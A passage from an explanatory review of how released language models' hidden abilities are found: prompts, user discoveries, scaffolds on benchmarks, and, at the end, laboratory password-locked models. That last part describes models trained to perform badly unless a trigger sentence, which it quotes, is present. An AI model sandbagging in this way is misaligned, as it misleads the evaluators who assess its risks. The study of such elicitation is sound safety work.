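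A large jump in score after a change of prompt may therefore mean only that the scoring program misread the format of the answers to the first prompt. This does not explain the MultiArith result, because the shorter phrase raised the score without step-by-step reasoning to just 22.7%, while the score with it stayed near 79%.

### Why the model did not show its working

Gwern speculates that GPT-3 left out the steps because it imitated text in which people seldom show their working, even though it needed the written steps as a memory. The tests also discouraged the model from writing steps. A standard prompt showed it several questions, each followed immediately by its answer, and a model that continues patterns will then answer the next question immediately too. Kojima and colleagues' ordinary test even ended with the words "The answer (arabic numerals) is", which are most naturally followed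 by a number. GPT-3's score of 3.3% on this test measures how well it could do several steps of arithmetic without writing anything down. Few people would do well under that restriction, so the score doesn't show that GPT-3 couldn't do arithmetic.

Wei and colleagues ran three experiments to find out which part of the written reasoning helped. They used PaLM and LaMDA, an earlier Google model, so the results are only indirect evidence about GPT-3.

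In one experiment, the model wrote one dot for each character in the equation it needed, then gave its answer. This gave it more computation but no written steps, and it scored about the same as with a standard prompt. In another, it gave its answer first and the reasoning afterwards. The examples of reasoning in the prompt might still have helped by bringing relevant knowledge to mind, but again the score hardly changed. When the model wrote only an equation, it did better on problems with one or two steps but gained little on GSM8K, where the hard part is often working out what the question means. All three results fit the idea that the model uses the steps it has written to produce the next ones.

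Wei and colleagues read 50 solutions in which LaMDA had reached the correct answer and found that the written reasoning was correct in 48. Of 50 solutions with wrong answers, 23 were correct apart from a small slip, such as a calculation error or a missing step. They left open whether the network was "actually reasoning", but the higher scores do not depend on the answer.

If written steps work as a memory for intermediate results, they should help little on problems that have none. In Kojima and colleagues' tests, prompting text-davinci-002 to reason step by step brought almost no gain or slightly worse results on two sets of easier arithmetic problems that do not require several steps. On multiple-choice questions about everyday life, its score fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. One question asked where a well-used toy car is likely to be. The model wrote that the car would be in a child's room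 and that a child's room is in a house, then chose "house". Without the written steps, it had chosen the correct answer, "child's room".

Extra steps could also spoil a correct solution in arithmetic. In one problem, Adam buys 13 tickets at nine dollars each and has four left after riding the Ferris wheel, and the task is to find how much he spent on the ride. The model reached the correct answer, 81 dollars, but then subtracted it from the price of all 13 tickets and answered 36. The program also cut off each response after 128 tokens, which left some solutions unfinished. A better prompt or a longer limit might have raised the scores further, so 44.3% is a minimum for what the original GPT-3 could do.

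### What the instruction adds today

According to Gwern, training models on step-by-step solutions had become standard by 2023 and accounted for large gains in ability. Telling a model to reason in steps helps less once it has learned to do so unprompted, and early tests of such prompts on newer models showed mixed results.

*Large Language Models Are Not Strong Abstract Reasoners* (2023) tested chain-of-thought prompts on abstract puzzles with GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and a smaller open model. The prompts did not improve results overall. GPT-3.5-turbo did better on two sets of puzzles, but all three models did worse on a multiple-choice set. The paper concludes that the quality of the prompt matters little and that the models fail because they cannot reason reliably. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one style of prompt, since OpenAI's 2020 arithmetic tests would have supported a similar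 conclusion about GPT-3.

*Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) compared GPT-4's judgements with people's. When the prompt included "Let's think step-by-step", GPT-4 only sometimes reasoned before it answered. At other times it gave no reasoning, or gave its score first and explained it afterwards, an order that had brought no benefit in Wei and colleagues' experiment. When a firmer instruction made it give reasons first, its judgements matched people's less well than without any such instruction. As with the toy car, these judgements don't depend on a chain of intermediate results.

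Written reasoning remained valuable after the instruction lost much of its effect. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) tested nine leading models on tasks that included mathematics, calendar planning and navigation, and found that step-by-step work could help with every task. By then, companies were also selling models trained to reason at length. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that one such OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics on the first attempt in May 2026.

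Adding the sentence made GPT-3 write out the steps instead of answering at once. A current reasoning model writes the steps with or without it, so comparing the two prompts would show almost no gain even if the steps were essential. To measure what the steps contribute, a tester has to prevent the model from writing them and see how far its score falls.

### How far the case generalises

GPT-3 shows that a released model can have a large ability that its developer's published tests miss, and that ordinary users can find it without changing the model. One example is enough to establish this, but not to estimate how common such abilities are, because this case became famous for the size of the effect. People presumably tried thousands of other prompts in the summer of 2020 that did nothing, and few papers were written about those.

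The short delay before the first discovery is an even weaker guide to how long other abilities might stay hidden. Researchers can date only the abilities that somebody has found, and the easiest ones tend to be found first. An ability that has stayed hidden in GPT-3 since 2020 would have gone unfound for more than six years, but it would not appear in any list of discoveries. An average based on known cases will therefore make hidden abilities seem quicker to find than they are. The delay also depends on how easily people can check the results. Anyone who got GPT-3 to work through a multiplication could quickly check the answer with a calculator, but an ability whose results take a laboratory or months of work to check could go unnoticed for much longer.

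## Abilities that users found in released models

OpenAI's staff missed other GPT-3 abilities besides step-by-step arithmetic. *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators* (Matuschak, 2023) quotes a news report of a talk by Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. Amodei said that OpenAI's staff were surprised during training to find that GPT-3 could speak Italian and write Python. They learned that it could also make websites in JavaScript only after release, from a user's tweet. He concluded that a developer has to put a model in front of a million people to discover some of what it can do.

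This discovery is less well documented than later ones. The anecdote doesn't include the tweet's date or say how good the websites were. The gap in OpenAI's knowledge may also have been small, since people who knew the model could write Python had good reason to expect it could write other code.

### Chess

On 18 September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues a text instead of holding a conversation. OpenAI described its capabilities as similar to those of GPT-3-era models. The same day, Slatton (2023) reported that it played chess at about 1800 Elo. A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent is expected to score about ten points in eleven games.

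Slatton had previously announced that GPT-4 could not play chess. He had given it long instructions, descriptions of the board and room to reason, but it lost badly to a program that looked one move ahead. For the new model he used a much plainer prompt, which gave a heading for a game between grandmasters and then the moves so far in the standard notation, PGN. The model supplied the next move. It beat the chess program Stockfish at a level rated about 1700 and lost respectably at about 2000. Slatton had hoped for a rating of about 1000 from GPT-4, and a player rated 1800 should take 99% of the points from a player at that level.

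Other users checked the claim. One had the model play 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and found that 99.7% of the model's 8,000 moves were legal. That leaves about 24 illegal moves in 180 games, so it's not surprising that Slatton saw none in a few games.

In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) tested a language model on positions that had never occurred online. It still played well, which is evidence against simple memorisation. He then gave it the same chess puzzles with the position reached either through the moves of a real game or through legal but absurd moves. The model did only half as well after the absurd moves, so a tester who used only those games would have badly underestimated it. Carlini suggests that it may have taken the players for beginners and predicted a beginner's next move, or that it may have lost track of the board.

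More systematic work supports the original report. Mathieu Acher set out to check Slatton's claim in his own study, *Debunking the Chessboard*, and *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) cites a rating of about 1750 from that work. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) used Carlini's prompt and found that illegal moves were rare. By contrast, the chat versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo in *LLM CHESS* (2025) lost every game before it finished because they failed to follow instructions.

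Some of that difference came from the chat format. Willison (2024) describes how the blogger Dynomight got GPT-4o, a chat model, to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct by putting three worked examples in the prompt and having the model repeat all the previous moves before choosing its own. GPT-4o had been public since May 2024, and these results appeared in November. *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* reports a comparison that isolates the effect of format. After fine-tuning to play chess, gpt-3.5-turbo did much better when it received the moves in one block than as alternating chat messages.

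Format cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap between base and chat versions is much smaller in other companies' models, as Rauno notes in *Rauno's Shortform*. Willison points to training data instead. In December 2023, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's training text included chess games, all between players rated 1800 or higher. Some people at OpenAI may already have known about the ability. Boris Power, an OpenAI employee, had earlier claimed that GPT-4 played at about 1800, and Slatton wrote that he now believed the claim.

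### Locations of photographs

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released in mid-April 2025, can crop, rotate and zoom in on a picture while they reason about it. Users soon began giving them photographs and asking where each was taken. On 17 April, TechCrunch's *The latest viral ChatGPT trend is doing reverse location search from photos* (2025) reported that o3 was good at deducing cities, landmarks and even restaurants from subtle clues.

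Guessing where a photo was taken is a poor example of an ability that the developer had missed. According to Manual do Usuário's *ChatGPT can guess the location of photos*, an example in OpenAI's announcement seems to have started the craze. The same article cites TechCrunch's finding that o3 was not much better at the task than the older GPT-4o. If so, people could have used the ability for most of a year before it became famous, and the announcement mainly prompted them to try it. The models could also search the web, so some of their success came from what they looked up.

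The published tests were small. Sam Patterson, a strong player of the location-guessing game GeoGuessr, played five rounds against o3. Willison (2025) reports that o3 won only two but finished slightly ahead on points because its winning guesses were so close to the correct locations. Patterson also put false GPS coordinates in the image files. One set pointed to Bangkok, and o3 rejected it because the scene looked Andean, which is fair evidence that it was using the picture. A reporter in TechRadar's *You can't hide from ChatGPT* got a very accurate answer, then noticed that the file name contained location information and switched to screenshots.

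### Authors of unsigned text

The journalist Kelsey Piper runs a set of private tests on each new model. On 17 April 2026, she announced that Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released the day before, had passed one of them by identifying her as the author of writing she had never published. SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026) reproduces her post.

In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper reports that Opus 4.7 named her as the most likely author of 125 words from a draft column about a foreign television series, while ChatGPT guessed Matt Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander. Opus 4.7 also recognised her in a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. It needed about 500 words to recognise her in a fantasy novel. To rule out leaks from her account, she used a private mode,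 had a friend repeat the test on his computer, and ran it through the API. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) reports that Claude needed 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel to identify the columnist Megan McArdle.

Earlier models had shown signs of the same ability. People with access to GPT-4's base model reported that it recognised the researcher Eric Drexler from a text he was drafting with its help. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Claude doesn't know who you are* said that Claude had been able to identify him since Opus 4.5. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (February 2026, two months before Piper's post), Lermen and colleagues used language models to match pseudonymous accounts across websites, although they gave the models web search and lists of candidates.

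A correct name is weak evidence that a model recognizes an author's writing, because the model may simply guess well-known writers. If Gemini answers "Scott Alexander" for most essays of a certain kind, Scott Alexander will see it succeed when he tests it with his own. One of Piper's readers similarly suspected that Claude named Piper because she was known for testing AI models this way. When Piper tried messages by a friend who had published little, Claude named the wrong people, including Piper.

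Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, ran a controlled test that addresses this objection. They used 15,136 anonymous reviews by 3,342 reviewers for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. The reviews had never been public, and one of the researchers had access to them because he had helped run the conference. The models had no web access and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 49%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5%.

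Across the study's datasets, only 0.3% of Fable 5.2's answers gave a wrong name with a stated confidence of 80% or more, so it was not just confidently repeating famous names. Success still depended heavily on how much of the author's work the model had been trained on. Opus 5.5 identified 92% of stories by writers it rated as very familiar, and none of the 91 by unknown writers.

The study confirms that later models have the ability, but it did not include Opus 4.7, so it doesn't show how good Piper's model was. It also measures more than writing style, because researchers usually review papers close to their own work, and the subject of a review therefore narrows down who could have written it. Paraphrasing a text with AI gave only partial protection, because clues in the content remained.

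### How long the discoveries took

| Ability | Model's release | First public report | Delay | Developer's own account | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 makes websites | 2020 | A user's tweet | Unknown | OpenAI learned of it from the tweet, according to Amodei | Anecdote only |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct plays chess | 18 September 2023 | 18 September 2023 | Under a day | Described as similar to GPT-3-era models | Confirmed |
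| GPT-4o plays chess with better prompts | May 2024 | November 2024 | Six months | Unclear | One blogger's experiments |
| o3 locates photographs | Mid-April 2025 | By 17 April 2025 | Days | An example in the announcement | Five rounds against one player |
| Opus 4.7 identifies authors | 16 April 2026 | 17 April 2026 | One day | Unclear | Confirmed in later models |

The shortest delays were short partly because users had prepared. Slatton had already built a chess bot for GPT-4, and Piper had a saved question to try on every new release. A delay of one day shows how quickly users notice an ability they are already looking for. Finding GPT-4o's chess ability took six months because somebody had to work out a new way to prompt the model.

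These quick discoveries also came with new models, so much of each improvement may come from the model itself. Opus 4.6 attributed Piper's film review to someone else a week before Opus 4.7 correctly named Piper. GPT-4o's chess and the original GPT-3's arithmetic are clearer cases of latent capability, because the better results came from changing the prompt.

### Recognising a software flaw and finding one

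People disagree about what counts as finding a hacking ability in an older model. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which it called its most capable model to date. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because of its skill at hacking. Some people then claimed that smaller or older models could recognise some of the same software flaws, which would mean that part of this dangerous ability was already widely available. Others replied that recognising a flaw in code that someone has already singled out is easier than finding the flaw unaided.

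The reply is a strong one. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which contains a serious flaw, and a small model flags the flawed function 90% of the time but also flags 5% of the sound ones. The model would look like an expert if it were shown only the flawed function, but running it on the whole program would produce about 500 false alarms and at most one real one, and somebody would have to check them all.

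The small model's skill could still matter, because an engineer might build a scaffold that goes through the program function by function and tests each alarm. Whether this system matches the stronger model depends on how many false alarms it can discard and how much that costs. A fair comparison would give both systems the same untouched program and the same budget, then count the real flaws each one found.

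### Claims that did not hold up

Some supposed tricks for getting more out of a model add nothing. Users have long advised one another to offer a model a tip or threaten it, but tests in 2025 found no dependable benefit. Chance makes such tricks look effective. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, a user who gets a wrong answer and tries again with the promise of a tip will get a correct answer six times out of ten, just as they would by repeating the original question.

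Other claims about models' abilities were premature. In May 2026, critics accused a writer of using AI for a story competing for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Granta, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked the magazine for trusting the answer. The story won the overall prize after a finding of no misconduct. Desai and colleagues argue that Granta trusted Claude only a few months too early, because the newest models detect AI-written text about as well as specialised software. They asked models whether a person or an AI had come up with a text's ideas, and whether a person or an AI had worded it. GPT-5.2, from 2025, answered both questions correctly for 59% of a sample of documents, compared with 91% for Fable 5.2.

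### What user reports leave out

Piper wrote that she reveals her private tests only when a model passes them. This is sensible, since publishing a test could spoil it, but it means the public doesn't hear about the tests that models still fail. Most users do something similar without thinking about it, because a failure, such as Claude not knowing who wrote a passage, hardly seems worth posting.

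Failures get reported once a claim is famous enough that people try to check it. A self-described minor blogger repeated Piper's test in *Claude knows who you are*, also on LessWrong, and Opus 4.7 reliably identified him from two new paragraphs and a short introduction. One reader who tried it had four successes and four failures, and thought the successes came more from subject matter than from style. Another reader later estimated that half of those who reported results had confirmed the ability and half had found the opposite. That estimate isn't a success rate, because the people who replied were mostly interested in the question and had plenty of writing online.

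Account settings can also skew the results. Opus 4.7 at first kept giving one of Piper's readers the names of other writers. He then realised that most of them were on a list in his saved preferences. After he deleted the list, the model repeatedly named Piper.

Users cannot see what a company changes behind a chat window. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) reports a critic's suspicion that OpenAI was hiring people to write some of GPT-3's responses. If a company did that for questions that had circulated as examples of failure, anyone who repeated one would see a better answer, but this would be little evidence of the model's ability on similar questions.

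Changes between versions are just as hard to interpret. The blogger who had replicated Piper's test tried again with Opus 4.8, which refused far more often and never identified him when it did guess. Another reader found that Opus 4.8 recognised him from 500 words of a forthcoming post, but later needed four rounds of persuasion before it would guess at a different text, and then failed. The readers could not tell from the replies alone whether Anthropic had trained the model to avoid such requests, the ability had weakened, or they had been unlucky. One of them suggested comparing a base model with the chat model made from it, which outsiders can do only when a developer publishes the weights of both.

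## Released models that scored higher with better scaffolds, tools and sampling

Users' discoveries usually rest on a few attempts with one prompt. Benchmarks allow a firmer comparison, because researchers can give the same model the same tasks twice and change only the scaffold, the program around the model. If the score rises, some of the gain may come from ability the model already had. But the programmer may also have built knowledge of the task into the scaffold, and the new setup may use more computation. Published scores and costs often make it possible to estimate roughly how much each factor contributed.

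### GPT-4 Turbo and SWE-agent

SWE-bench consists of 2,294 real problems from 12 popular Python projects. The model is given a description of a problem and must change the project's code so that a set of tests passes. In the earliest setup, a search program picked the files whose words best matched the description, and the model wrote its correction in one go, without opening other files or running anything. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31% of the problems this way.

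The same model solved 12.47% in the scaffold that Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) describe in *SWE-agent*. It now worked in a loop, writing a thought and a command at each turn. The scaffold ran the command and returned the result as text. The commands let the model search the project, read a file 100 lines at a time, replace a range of lines and run code. If an edit introduced a syntax error, the editor discarded the edit and showed the model the error. The scaffold also shortened all but the last five results to a single line each, so that old output didn't crowd out new information.

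Yang and colleagues tested simpler setups on a subset of 300 problems.

| Setup with GPT-4 Turbo | Problems solved | Average cost of a solved problem, in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Search program picks files, model answers once | 2.67% | 0.13 |
| Ordinary command line | 7.33% | 0.79 |
| Ordinary command line and a worked example | 11.00% | 1.46 |
| SWE-agent | 18.00% | 1.67 |

Just over half of the 15-point gain came from giving the model a worked example and letting it explore and try things on an ordinary command line. This cost eleven times as much as a single answer, so extra computation explains part of the improvement. The last seven points came from better commands, which raised the cost by only 14%, so little of that gain came from extra computation.

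The researchers used some knowledge of the task to design those commands. They read the model's attempts at a few practice problems and adjusted the scaffold to prevent common mistakes. But they added only a convenient way to read and edit code, with no hints about how to solve any particular problem. A badly designed tool could lower the score. When the search command showed matches one at a time, GPT-4 Turbo tended to page through all of them, which could use up its budget. It solved 12.0% of the problems with this command, compared with 15.7% when it had no special search command.

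The scaffold also changed which model scored higher. With the search program, Claude 3 Opus solved 3.79% of the full benchmark, almost three times GPT-4 Turbo's score. Inside SWE-agent, which the researchers had developed with GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus solved 10.46%, less than GPT-4 Turbo. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of 66 configurations in which rankings of newer models also reversed between scaffolds, and another in which changing the scaffold shifted a single model's score by up to 28 points on GAIA, a test for AI assistants.

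A simpler scaffold can work better than a more elaborate one. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), GPT-4o scored 23.2% on SWE-bench problems with SWE-agent but 38.8% with Agentless, a scaffold designed to give the model less freedom.

### GPT-4o and thousands of programs

An ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. In June 2024, about five weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4o, Ryan Greenblatt (2024) reported in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* that the model solved 50% of a sample of 100 public test puzzles. The best earlier score on a similarly difficult set was 34%.

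His method had four steps.

1. A program turned each grid into text as well as a picture, because GPT-4o often misread the colours in pictures. For some puzzles, the text also listed the cells that differed between the two grids.
2. GPT-4o read several worked examples that Greenblatt had written by hand, reasoned about the rule, and wrote a Python program to carry it out. It did this about 5,000 times per puzzle.
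3. A computer ran every program on the example grids. Greenblatt's scaffold took the 12 most promising ones, showed GPT-4o what each had actually produced, and collected about 3,000 attempts at a correction.
4. The programs that got every example right voted on the answer for the new grid, and the scaffold submitted the three most popular answers.

With an early prompt and 1,024 programs per puzzle, GPT-4o solved 25%. Better prompts raised that to 30%, and increasing the number of programs to about 5,100 raised it to 37%. The corrections added the last 13 points. They also used extra samples, but Greenblatt found that each doubling of the number of programs added about three points, so 3,000 more first attempts would have added only about two. Most of the 13 points therefore came from GPT-4o's ability to use feedback on its own mistakes. The smaller gains are less certain, because the standard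 error on 100 puzzles is about five points. The breakdown also doesn't show how much the first thousand programs improved on a single attempt.

Greenblatt spent six days on the project and used more than a thousand times as much computation per puzzle as earlier work. He acknowledges that the earlier methods might also have done better with that much computation. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, later reported his score as 43%, with 2,048 programs per puzzle.

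### The same scaffold with a weaker model inside

Replacing GPT-4o with a much weaker model would show how much the scaffold contributes to the score. Suppose a correct program is 100 tokens long, and the model has the same fixed probability of writing each token acceptably. The chance that a single attempt is correct is that probability raised to the 100th power, and the pass@$k$ formula gives the chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts.

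| Chance of an acceptable token | Chance that one program is correct | Chance of a correct program in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 in 169 | Almost certain |
| 90% | 1 in 38,000 | 12% |
| 80% | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in a million |

These figures are invented, and a real puzzle has many correct programs, but they illustrate how thousands of attempts help a model that is already fairly close to the answer and do almost nothing for one that is far from it. Greenblatt points out that choosing the best of 6,000 random Python programs would not work. The scaffold could only select promising programs from those GPT-4o wrote, so GPT-4o must have been producing programs close to the right one.

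The amount of computation still matters. Most of these successes fall within GPT-4o's underlying capability if the budget allows 8,000 programs per puzzle, but outside it if the budget allows only one. Greenblatt estimated that his method would need about two million samples per puzzle to reach 70%, but he doubted that the trend would continue that far. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* argues that no amount of extra computation would have let GPT-4 match o3, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length.

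### Simple agents on security exercises

*InterCode* (2023) introduced a set of 100 security exercises for language models, taken from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students. In each exercise, the player must find a piece of text, called a flag, hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system.

In December 2024, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, reported in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* that a simple agent solved nearly all the exercises it attempted, well above earlier results. Because the agent was simple, its programmer's knowledge can explain less of the score, and people with modest skills could probably get similar results from the same model.

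Some of the difference from earlier scores may have come from repairs to the test. Palisade fixed minor technical faults and left out some impossible exercises, as Google DeepMind had done. If a model solves 60 of 100 exercises and the testers then drop ten impossible ones, its score rises from 60% to 67% even though it hasn't solved any more exercises.

### Three models and a panel of judges

ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of grid puzzles that ARC Prize designed partly to resist brute-force search. On 3 February 2026, ARC Prize announced that a system built by one independent researcher, using models anyone could pay to use, had set a new highest verified score. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports that the system solved 72.9% of the puzzles in ARC Prize's semi-private set, which entrants cannot see. The best model on its own, GPT-5.2 Pro, solved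 54.2%.

Land's system produced up to 29 candidate answers per puzzle: 21 from GPT-5.2, seven from Gemini 3 and one from Claude Opus 4.5. Some candidates came from a text version of the puzzle, some from a picture, and some from a program the model wrote to carry out the rule. If the first eight candidates largely agreed, the system skipped the rest. Three separate runs of GPT-5.2 then acted as judges. Each read all the candidates and their reasoning, then chose a first answer, worth two points, and a second, worth one. The two answers with the most points became the system's two permitted guesses.

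On one puzzle, twelve candidates gave one wrong answer, eight gave another, and only one was right. A vote would have missed the correct answer, but the judges compared the candidates' reasoning and included it among their choices. Such cases were uncommon. Land analysed 167 test grids from the public puzzles, of which the system solved 128. Taking the most common answers would have solved 120. The judges' choices solved another seven, and a judge solved one more by combining parts of several wrong answers. On 17 other grids, the models produced a correct answer but the judges did not choose it.

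The gain from 54.2% to 72.9% therefore reflects several differences. Land's system could draw on whichever of three models did best on a puzzle, so the comparison isn't between two setups of one model. The system also used far more computation. GPT-5.2 alone, at its highest setting, solved 52.9% of the puzzles at $1.90 each. Land's system solved twenty percentage points more, but cost about twenty times as much, at $38.99 per puzzle. Land suspects that failed requests to OpenAI's servers raised the cost, because a run on the public puzzles cost about half as much.

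Land's knowledge of the puzzles shaped the system in small ways. He compared nine ways of writing a grid as text, and the poor ones reduced performance by roughly a tenth. He also found that slightly distorted pictures worked better than exact ones. But when he told the models how to reason, for example by looking for symmetry or listing the objects first, they did worse on the hardest puzzles, so he kept the instructions short. He tuned the final design on the public puzzles, where it scored 76.1%. The score fell only slightly, to 72.9%, on unseen puzzles, which suggests that little of the gain came from tuning.

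A finer breakdown would require repeated runs of the system, each with one part removed, which Land could not afford at about $2,400 a run. Each headline score comes from a single run, so nobody knows how much it would vary between runs.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize scores a completed level by dividing the human baseline's number of actions by the model's and squaring the result, so a model that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1%. ARC Prize reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best model scored 0.50% at the benchmark's launch in March 2026.

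On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published two scores for it on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The harnesses differed mainly in what Astra could keep from one move to the next.

OpenAI had described the problem five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Before each reply, its models write reasoning that users don't see. The official harness discarded that reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped its oldest parts. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and replaced long histories with a summary,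 a step called compaction. With these two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

The Provider Adapter harness makes the same two features available in ARC Prize's own tests. With the Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The table lists Astra's scores and the cost of each run at several levels of reasoning effort.

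| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% (26,098 dollars) | 98.6% (17,332 dollars) |
| High | 54.8% (40,705 dollars) | 99.9% (18,817 dollars) |
| Medium | 38.6% (48,090 dollars) | 98.4% (19,285 dollars) |
| None | 35.2% (49,791 dollars) | 96.7% (23,457 dollars) |

The two headline scores come from different settings, but the gain at maximum effort is almost as large. Extra computation cannot explain the gain, because the higher-scoring runs cost less. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter. The adapter also contained no advice about the games. Nearly all of the gain therefore reflects ability that Astra already had but could not use while it kept losing its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize did not test the two added features separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

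ARC Prize nevertheless treats 62.7% as the like-for-like score. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and all the information needed to solve the games, whereas the adapter relies on features that each company designs for its own models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many news reports, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

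However, 99.9% is the better measure of what Astra can do, because the adapter uses documented features that any developer can turn on. A risk estimate based on the Standard harness would have been for a weaker system than customers could build that week.

### Knowledge of the task inside the scaffold

A scaffold can also contain the answers. To show this, ARC Prize released one that scores 100% on every public ARC-AGI-3 game by replaying moves recorded from human players. It would score the same with a weak model or no model. For this reason, ARC Prize leaves public games out of its official leaderboard.

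Other scaffolds give the model a strategy but leave it to choose the moves. ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds of this kind around three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. In a variant of one game, a scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in another game the score stayed at 0%. The first result shows that the model could read the screen and play well once it had a suitable strategy, but not that it could have found the strategy itself. The second result suggests that it often couldn't.

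*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compares a specialised agent with a more general one. The specialised agent had to keep a written description of how the game worked and followed a structured series of prompts. The general agent received the same information about the game's format but had to decide for itself whether to keep such a description. The specialised scaffold could outperform the general one without containing any solutions, because a person had already chosen a good way to work. The agents differed in several ways, so the comparison could not isolate the most important difference.

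NVIDIA reported an even larger gain with AVO, an agent system it had first used to speed up code for graphics chips. AVO keeps a lasting memory of earlier work, and a supervising program steps in when the agent gets stuck. Using Claude Opus 5, it completed all 183 levels of the public games and scored 100%. ARC Prize had measured about 30% for the model without AVO, but on the semi-private games. NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference to AVO, because the two tests used different reasoning settings and conditions. AVO is less likely to have held solutions to the games because it came from another field, but its designers did adapt the interface to this benchmark.

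A programmer deserves less of the credit for a result when the model builds its own tools. In another test, ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way, then added others for combat and for predicting the patrols. ARC Prize attributes such results to the model and its tools together. But Astra designed these tools, so the model deserves most of the credit for them.

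### How soon the gains came, and what the next models did

| Model | Gain from the setup | Time after the model's release | Later model without the special setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | SWE-bench, 1.31% to 12.47% | About six months | No direct comparison, since models need some scaffold to edit the files |
| GPT-4o | ARC-AGI, up to 50% | Five weeks | Claude Opus 5, 97.5% |
| GPT-5.2 and two others | ARC-AGI-2, 72.9% against 54.2% | Days | Claude Opus 5, 90.4% |
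| GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% to 99.9% | Same day | None so far |

The last two delays are short because most of the work was done before each model came out. Land developed his design over several months with older models, put in GPT-5.2 when it came out in December 2025, and submitted the system on December 15. Likewise, OpenAI had published the settings behind the adapter before it released Astra. A scaffold built for one model can therefore raise the next model's score as soon as that model is released, so the public sees the gains from the new model and the scaffold together.

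With little or no scaffolding, newer models have also overtaken the older systems. ARC Prize tests models on the first two versions of ARC-AGI with no scaffold and, by default, no tools. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model reached the scores in the table under those conditions by July 2026. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% on SWE-bench with a deliberately minimal scaffold, up from 52.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

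These later successes don't prove that the earlier models had the same ability, because the later models may have gained it from new training. Some of that training may copy the scaffolds. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas from scaffolds will end up inside the models, as chain of thought did. Land likewise expects the advantage of a fixed system like his to shrink as its models improve.

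An expensive scaffold can give early warning of what a later model will do more easily. For this reason, Greenblatt argued in 2024 that benchmarks should allow much more computation. He expects a task that a method can do today at ten times the cost of human labour to cost far less within a few years. Land's system fits part of that argument. It passed 70% on ARC-AGI-2 at more than twice the cost of paying people to solve the puzzles, and within six months of the announcement a single model had passed 90%.

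## Laboratory experiments on recovering hidden abilities

Nobody knows the highest score GPT-4o could reach on the ARC-AGI puzzles, so a better scaffold shows only that earlier scores understated its ability. Researchers can avoid this problem in the laboratory by hiding an ability themselves. They record how well a model does a task, train it to do the task badly, and then measure how much of the lost performance each elicitation method recovers.

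### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contains a password. To lock programming ability, they took an openly available 7-billion-parameter model that wrote code well and had a much weaker 1-billion-parameter model attempt the same problems. They then trained the stronger model to give good answers when the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" appeared before and after the problem, and to imitate the weaker model's answers otherwise. Most of the problems without the password included a wrong one, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so that only the right sentence would unlock the ability.

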